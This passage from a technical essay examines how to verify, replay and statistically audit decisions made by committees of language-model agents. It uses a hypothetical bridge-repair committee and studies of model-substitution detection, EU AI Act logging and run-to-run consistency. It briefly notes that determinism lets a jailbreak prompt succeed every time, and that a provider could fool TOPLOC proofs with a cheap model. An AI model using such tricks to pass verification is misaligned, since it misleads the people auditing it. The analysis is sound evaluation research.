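| KV cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's summary gives a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but that score covers all thresholds, including ones with many false alarms. With at most 1 percent false alarms, the score at 300 tokens is 0.977, which is still good.

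The bridge committee's nine messages total about 900 tokens. That would be enough to detect 4-bit weights but not to detect the compressed cache reliably. The result also covers all the messages together, so it can't show which one a different model wrote.

### What can hide inside the tolerance?

The temperature change went undetected because Karvonen and colleagues had pooled honest runs from different GPUs and different ways of dividing the model among them, which widened the range that counts as normal. When the provider and the verifier used the same setup, the verifier could detect the same change from a few thousand tokens. Accepting a wider range of setups therefore makes a provider's dishonesty harder to detect.

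Deciding which runs count as honest can require judgment. One correctly configured run of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using different inference software, diverged from the reference about as much as a run with a compressed cache. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main pool because including it would have made the compressed cache look normal too.

A high score doesn't prove cheating either. When the researchers tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, two produced text close to what the advertised model would produce, and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference.

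Averaging can also hide rare changes. In another test, a simulated bug made the software choose randomly between the top two candidates at 1 percent of positions. The average did not detect this bug for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the largest divergences detected it with 10,000 tokens. If someone replaced one word in a committee's transcript with a nearly tied alternative, S would barely change, even if that word altered the decision.

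*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. For every 32 new tokens, the provider stores the 128 largest values from the model's last layer in a 258-byte proof. Rounding affects large values less than small ones. The verifier recomputes the stored values and rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 have a different exponent. It also rejects the proof if the mantissas of the values with matching exponents differ by a mean of more than 10 or a median of more than 8.

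Honest runs on different GPUs and attention kernels produced at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt produced at least 67, and using another model produced at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false alarms and no missed changes. But they chose the thresholds after examining some of the same honest runs, so the absence of false alarms on those runs is weaker evidence than it seems.

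They also note that the method could miss small edits to the prompt or a little extra training, which may change the internal values too slightly to detect. Computing in an 8-bit format is hard to distinguish from BF16 unless the hardware and attention kernel match. A provider could also let a cheap model write the whole answer, then have the expensive model read it once to produce a valid proof. Karvonen and colleagues' seed-based test makes this trick much harder, because the cheap model would have to choose almost the same tokens as the expensive one.

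*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers belonging to strangers, used TOPLOC to check these contributors' work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. It also ran separate checks on sampling. The verifier examines only some answers, and contributors don't know which, so they have a reason to be honest throughout.

Cryptographic proofs would need no tolerance, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one existing method would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving the bridge committee's messages would take more than ten days.

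All the tolerance-based checks need the model's weights, so a customer can't use them on a closed model. They also don't verify the recorded prompt. If someone had entered a false price of 2 million in both the log and Agent 2's prompt, the model's answer to that prompt would pass. A pass shows only that the model could have written this transcript, and another run might have ended with a different recommendation.

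### Does the law ask for logs or for reruns?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and overseeing its operation. The article doesn't mention running a system again or getting the same result.

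*Article 12* lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Another copy of *Article 12* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

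Even where the article applies to a committee, it doesn't clearly require logs detailed enough for playback. A log could record that Agent 2 queried the price database at 10:04 without storing the answer, and playback would stop at that query. An operator who wants playback should therefore store every request and answer in full, even if the law requires less.

A complete technical log may still record too little for the law's purposes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a perfect playback of the agents' messages would not show that a town engineer had approved the bridge recommendation without reading it.

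## What do repeated runs establish about stability?

To measure how often a committee would reach the same decision again, researchers have to run the models afresh many times and count the matching decisions. Playback can't measure this because it returns the recorded decision however unreliable the committee is.

### What ten identical decisions rule out

Suppose an auditor runs the bridge committee ten times, with the same briefing but a new seed each time, and gets ten recommendations for repair. Let d be the deviation rate, the chance that a new run recommends something else. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no deviation in n runs is

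P(no deviation) = (1 − d)^n

With d = 26 percent and n = 10, this comes to about 5 percent. A committee that deviates in a quarter of its runs would therefore pass the auditor's test about once in 20 attempts. By convention, statisticians reject any value of d that would make the observed result less than 5 percent likely. The highest value that survives is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence:

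d_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all with the same decision | Deviation rate still possible at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent |
| 8 | 31 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

Ruling out a deviation rate of 5 percent or more at 95 percent confidence takes 59 runs that all reach the same decision, and ruling out 1 percent takes 299. When more than about 20 runs all agree, the upper bound on the deviation rate is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs, so halving the bound requires twice as many runs.

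Ten identical decisions don't show that the committee deviates as often as the bound allows, since a perfectly stable committee would also produce them. Ten runs can't distinguish such a committee from one that deviates a quarter of the time. If one of the ten runs deviates, the bound rises to 39 percent. An auditor needs 93 runs to rule out a deviation rate of 5 percent when one run deviates. The auditor also has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because stopping when the results look good makes the bound too low.

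### Pairwise agreement and unanimity

Researchers who test many cases usually report how well the runs agree. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that match. If option a wins in c_a of k runs, it is

A = Σ_a c_a(c_a − 1) / (k(k − 1))

If five runs end A, A, A, A, B, six of the ten pairs of runs match, so pairwise agreement is 60 percent. Unanimity, a stricter measure, is 1 if all k runs match and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 here. Its average over many cases is the share of cases on which every run agreed.

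Expected unanimity falls as runs are added, because each run is another chance for a deviation, while expected pairwise agreement stays the same. If the committee chooses option a with probability p_a, the expected values over k runs are Σ p_a^k for unanimity and Σ p_a² for pairwise agreement. A committee that recommends repair 90 percent of the time and replacement 10 percent has an expected pairwise agreement of 82 percent. The same committee's chance of unanimity is 73 percent over three runs, 59 percent over five and 43 percent over eight. The committee with the 70–25–5 split would be unanimous over five runs only 17 percent of the time.

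Some studies instead compare every run with a reference run. In the example with four A's and one B, three of the other four runs match if the reference is an A, and none match if it is the B. Khatchadourian therefore asks researchers to state how they chose the reference, since comparing runs with the most frequent result measures something different from comparing them with the first run.

Unequal numbers of runs can distort a comparison between models. When Khatchadourian's agents triaged compliance alerts, models on local machines ran eight times per case and hosted models three times. GPT-OSS, an open model with 20 billion weights, reached the same decision in all eight runs on 86 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all three of its runs on 82 percent. Over eight runs, Sonnet's figure would probably have fallen to between 59 and 80 percent, depending on how unevenly the variation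 was spread across cases. With equal numbers of runs, the gap is therefore likely to be much wider than four points.

### What counts as the same result?

The compliance agents could check a sanctions list, look up a customer's profile and calculate a risk score before deciding whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate an alert. The table gives the percentage of cases on which all runs agreed, at three levels of comparison. Each model handled 50 cases except Gemini Pro, which handled 44.

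| Model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tool sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 100 | 92 |
| Gemini Flash | 3 | 68 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemini Pro | 3 | 68 | 59 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 100 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 98 | 44 |

Sonnet repeated its decision on 82 percent of cases but its tool sequence on only 44 percent. It used the same set of tools every time, so only the order or number of calls varied. This variation is probably harmless if the lookups are independent. Gemini Pro's variation looks more serious, because on about 40 percent of cases it used a tool in one run but not in another.

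GPT-OSS shows the opposite pattern, with tool sequences that are more stable than its decisions. In three cases, its decision changed between runs while the tool sequence stayed the same, so an auditor who compared only tool sequences would have counted those cases as stable.

A model can also score 100 percent by never calling a tool, as a seventh model, Granite 3.3, did at all three levels.

These figures come from the current version of the paper, which claims much less than the abstract of its workshop version. Khatchadourian's workshop abstract covered 74 combinations of model and task at temperature zero, with 8 to 24 runs each. It reported that small models were 100 percent deterministic and that the largest needed validation samples 3.7 times as large for the same statistical reliability. It also reported that more consistent models based their answers more closely on the evidence,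 with a correlation of 0.45.

The current version keeps only 12 configurations, with three or eight runs per case. It drops a sample-size rule that Khatchadourian now describes as unvalidated, a third task whose totals and labels were inconsistent, and the correlation. The "faithfulness score" in the logs measured only whether a decision matched a label written in advance, not the use of evidence. The Anthropic models did not run at temperature zero, because the software logged a temperature of zero but left the setting out of its requests. GPT-OSS was only 86 percent consistent, which contradicts the claim that small models repeat themselves perfectly.

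### Ten runs in the same hour

All the bounds so far assume independent runs. Ten runs in the same hour on the same service may have the same model version, cache and price database entries, and a similar server load. A silent model update, which Joshi and colleagues also warn of, would affect every later run. If ten greedy runs get identical batch sizes, they will produce ten identical transcripts and should be counted as one observation.

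Correlated runs are worth fewer independent ones, just as correlated agents are worth fewer independent voters. If n runs come in sessions of m runs each, and two runs in the same session have correlation ρ, the effective number is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Sixty runs, split into six sessions of ten with a within-session correlation of ρ = 0.5, provide about as much information as 11 independent runs. If all sixty produced the same decision, the true deviation rate could still be as high as about 24 percent, compared with 5 percent if the runs were independent.

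An auditor can't estimate ρ from runs that all agree, because they contain no variation to divide between sessions. The auditor has to address this in the design of the test, for example by spreading the runs over different days, times and servers, clearing the cache between them, and logging the model version each time. Even then, the result covers only the period of the test, so three hundred runs in October can't rule out a change in the model in November.

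### Did the agents vary, or the judge?

A language model that judges whether a run succeeded adds variation of its own. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *MM-ToolSandBox*, using 258 tasks in which an agent reads images and operates simulated apps. A second model plays the user, and a third judges the result.

Repeating the entire benchmark three times, with a fresh environment, user and agent each time, gave a standard deviation in success rate of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Having the judge score a fixed set of runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79, respectively.

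Each new run also receives a new judgment. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

σ²_total = σ²_run + σ²_judge

For GPT-5.4, this leaves a variance of 1.21² − 0.95² ≈ 0.56 for the runs themselves, or a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. For Kimi, the same subtraction gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Three values are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The measurements support the conclusion that both kinds of noise are small compared with the larger gaps between models, but they can't separate the two, and the judge alone could account for most of the variation.

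Repeated judging also can't reveal a consistent bias. Three people labelled 100 of the runs, and their majority vote passed 44, whereas the judge passed 34. The usual judge passed Claude 4.5 Opus on 48.8 percent of tasks, while a Gemini model passed it on 53.5 percent and a Qwen model on 58.5 percent. Changing the judge hardly affected the ranking of the agents, but it moved their scores far more than having the same judge score the runs again.

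The bridge committee avoids this problem because it ends in a formal vote, so a deterministic parser always extracts the same decision from the same transcript. Other committees end with a statement such as "repair, provided the diversion costs stay low", and a language model has to decide which option won. Operators of these committees should have the model read the same transcripts several times before attributing variation in the decisions to the agents.

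### More runs or more tasks?

An average can stay stable while many individual results change. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested single agents on 80 simulated scientific systems. Each agent ran experiments within a limited budget and wrote equations that had to predict the system's behavior under new conditions. Two agents tried all 80 systems three times, and two stronger ones tried 20 of them three times.

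| Agent | Systems | Never solved | Solved once | Solved twice | Solved three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 55 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 58 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

DeepSeek solved 18 systems on each of two attempts, but only 12 of them were the same both times. It solved six others only on the first attempt and another six only on the second, so the totals alone don't show that its results changed.

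The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in outcomes lies between tasks rather than between runs on the same task. It is 1 if every run on a task gives the same outcome. It was 0.69 for Gemini, 0.66 for DeepSeek, 0.55 for Claude and 0.45 for GPT.

Ji and colleagues also divided the variance in the first attempts of nine agents into three parts. The difficulty of the systems accounted for 53 percent, and differences in how well agents suited particular fields accounted for 6 percent. The remaining 41 percent was specific to the combination of agent and system. They used the repeated attempts to estimate how much of that 41 percent was chance. For DeepSeek and Gemini, it was 63 percent. For GPT and Claude, the variance between attempts was larger than the whole 41 percent share, which is possible because that share is an average over all nine agents. GPT and Claude solve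 about half of the systems, and outcomes vary most when success and failure are equally likely.

Some of the variation may also have come from a change in how the models were accessed. The accounts for GPT and Claude ran out of credit during the study, so Ji and colleagues moved 34 of the 80 repeat attempts to a different provider route.

A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more runs per task. With m tasks and k runs on each, the variance of the average score is

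σ²_task / m + σ²_run / (mk)

Extra runs on the same tasks reduce only the second term. If the total number of runs, mk, is fixed, the average is most precise when every run uses a different task. Ji and colleagues calculate that three attempts on each of 27 systems would give 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance of one attempt on each of 80.

This advice applies to a model's average score. An auditor of the bridge decision wants to know how often the committee would recommend repair on one particular briefing. That requires many runs on the same briefing, because testing the committee on 80 others won't show it.

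### When every rerun is identical

With greedy decoding and an engine that gives the same bits every time, the bridge committee will produce the same transcript in all 299 reruns. The formula then gives a bound of 1 percent, although the true rate for exact reruns is zero. Neither figure measures stability when the briefing is reworded. Shimao and colleagues' committee replayed exactly but often changed its recommendation after a reworded briefing.

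The reruns are uninformative because nothing varies between them. An auditor would learn much more by running 59 different rewordings once each. If all 59 led to repair, the auditor could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a deviation rate of 5 percent or more among rewordings of that kind. The bound would not cover other kinds of rewording. If one language model wrote all 59 versions, for example, they may share a style that a town clerk would never use.

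### Varying one thing at a time

A test of stability should start with a list of changes that ought not to affect the decision, such as restarting the software. Khatchadourian recommends writing this list before comparing any results. Raising the repair cost from 4 million to 6 million doesn't belong on it, because a committee that then switches to replacement may be responding sensibly to new evidence.

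The bridge committee's auditor could then vary one factor at a time and keep the others as they were.

| What varies | Runs | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 exact reruns | Whether the auditor really controls everything else |
| Seed | 100 seeds | The normal split between repair, replacement and closure |
| Wording | 10 rewordings, 20 seeds each | Whether the phrasing of the briefing shifts the split |
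| Order | All 6 speaking orders, 20 seeds each | Whether it matters who speaks first |
| Hardware | The same 100 seeds on another type of GPU | Whether a change of machine shifts the split |

The seed tests come early because they provide the baseline for the other tests. If a committee's decisions split 70–25–5 across seeds, two runs with different seeds disagree about 45 percent of the time. So if the committee samples its tokens, a single changed decision after a rewording doesn't show that the rewording caused the change. Using the same seed for both versions only partly helps, because after the first changed word the same random numbers apply to different text.

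The auditor has to compare splits instead. Suppose repair wins 70 of 100 runs with the original briefing and 60 of 100 with a rewording. The standard error of the difference is about 6.7 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs of each version, the standard error would be about 3.3 points, and the same gap would be fairly convincing evidence of a real difference.

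Testing several rewordings gives a more useful measure. With 20 seeds per rewording, chance alone would make the share of runs that recommend repair vary between rewordings with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the auditor finds a standard deviation of 20 points, the wording contributes about √(20² − 10²) ≈ 17 points.

Order is worth testing because agents may give extra weight to whatever they read first. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran committees of ten agents that read each other's answers in order of stated confidence, starting with the most confident. The agents mainly followed the majority, but the first answer had some extra influence. The researchers didn't try other orders, so this influence could come from the answer's position or from its stated confidence. They did shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions, because models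 tend to favour particular letters. The bridge committee's auditor could likewise swap the labels A, B and C.

Changing the GPU will alter most transcripts even with the same seeds. The split should stay about the same if the GPUs differ only in rounding. A clear shift would suggest a larger change, such as a different number format or software default.

Testing factors separately can miss effects that depend on how they are combined. A rewording might matter only when Agent 3 speaks first, and in the experiments by Shimao and colleagues, the combined effect of roles and mixed models wasn't the sum of their separate effects. A factorial design covers such cases by testing every combination. Three wordings, six speaking orders and two types of GPU give 36 combinations, or 360 runs with ten seeds each. The comparison for each factor uses all 360 runs, with 180 on each type of GPU, for example.

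### Does deterministic inference hide the distribution?

Joshi and colleagues object to bitwise identity as a default goal because a system that always returns the same answer hides the model's probability distribution over answers. In their example, a model continuing a recipe gives "eggs" a probability of 50.0 percent and "butter" 49.9 percent. A deterministic engine with greedy decoding will return "eggs" every time, so the user can't tell that "butter" was almost as likely.

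With longer texts, greedy decoding may miss the most common decision. Suppose a message begins with "We" 60 percent of the time and with "The" otherwise. After "We", the agent recommends repair 55 percent of the time and replacement 45 percent. After "The", it always recommends replacement. Greedy decoding chooses "We" and then repair, but sampling leads to replacement 67 percent of the time.

Joshi and colleagues report that tests using a single deterministic answer underestimate both what a model can do and how fragile it is. They also report that models that seem perfectly reliable on the standard version of a prompt often fail on paraphrased or reordered versions, and that rare unsafe answers appear only after many samples and variations. Determinism can also help an attacker, they add, because a prompt that has broken through a model's safeguards once will do so every time.

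These are good reasons not to judge a model by a single run, but they don't count against deterministic engines. A deterministic engine can also sample, and each seed then gives a repeatable run. An auditor can run the bridge committee with seeds 1 to 300, count the decisions, and later replay seed 217 to find out why the committee decided to close the bridge. Joshi and colleagues overlook this option partly because their definition of bitwise determinism rules out sampling.

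Repeated runs at temperature zero don't reveal the model's distribution on an ordinary, nondeterministic engine either, because rounding changes the output only when the top options are nearly tied. If the model gave "eggs" 60 percent and "butter" 40 percent, greedy decoding would return "eggs" almost every time, even on a busy server, while sampling would return "butter" in 40 percent of runs.

Their point about cost is stronger. Deterministic modes are usually slower, and someone who only wants to know the committee's split doesn't need to replay individual runs. An ordinary engine with sampling will give practically the same split for less money, if rounding has little effect on the probabilities.

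### Consistent but wrong

Agreement between runs doesn't depend on what the correct answer is. If a committee gives the same answer in 90 percent of its runs, five runs will all agree 59 percent of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Measures of success need a correct answer to compare with. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one of k runs is right) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

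P(all k runs are right) = p^k

If a committee has a 60 percent chance of being right on each of five independent runs, the chance that at least one run is right is 99 percent, and the chance that all five are right is 8 percent. The first figure is relevant if someone can recognise the right answer among the five, and the second if the committee must be right every time.

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, agents that debated agreed more but were less accurate than agents that revised their answers alone. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered difficult university-level questions over three rounds. When the agents read each other's reasoning, on average 90.1 percent of them ended up with the most common answer, and the committee was right on 60.7 percent of questions. When each agent revised alone, agreement was 81.7 percent and accuracy 66.7 percent. After the debate, at least one agent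 still had the right answer on 74.3 percent of questions, but the committee often voted for a wrong one.

This is agreement within a run, but comparing separate runs would not have exposed the problem either. On a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of the Qwen committees had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points across runs. The committees answered 58.8 percent of the problems correctly when they debated, compared with 63.2 percent when the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Debating committees were reliably worse, but detecting this required knowing the correct answers.

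Weak agents can look more consistent than strong ones because they often fail on every attempt. In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, DeepSeek and Gemini had the same outcome in all three attempts on 66 and 68 of 80 systems (82.5% and 85%), while GPT and Claude did so on 12 and 13 of their 20 systems (60% and 65%). Most of the consistent outcomes for DeepSeek and Gemini were failures.

A policy question like the one about the bridge may have no correct answer to compare with, though some of the facts behind it can be checked. In every rerun with the original price data, Agent 2 would look up the same figure of 4 million, which leaves out the cost of diverting traffic. Three hundred recommendations for repair would all share that omission, and their agreement would not reveal it.
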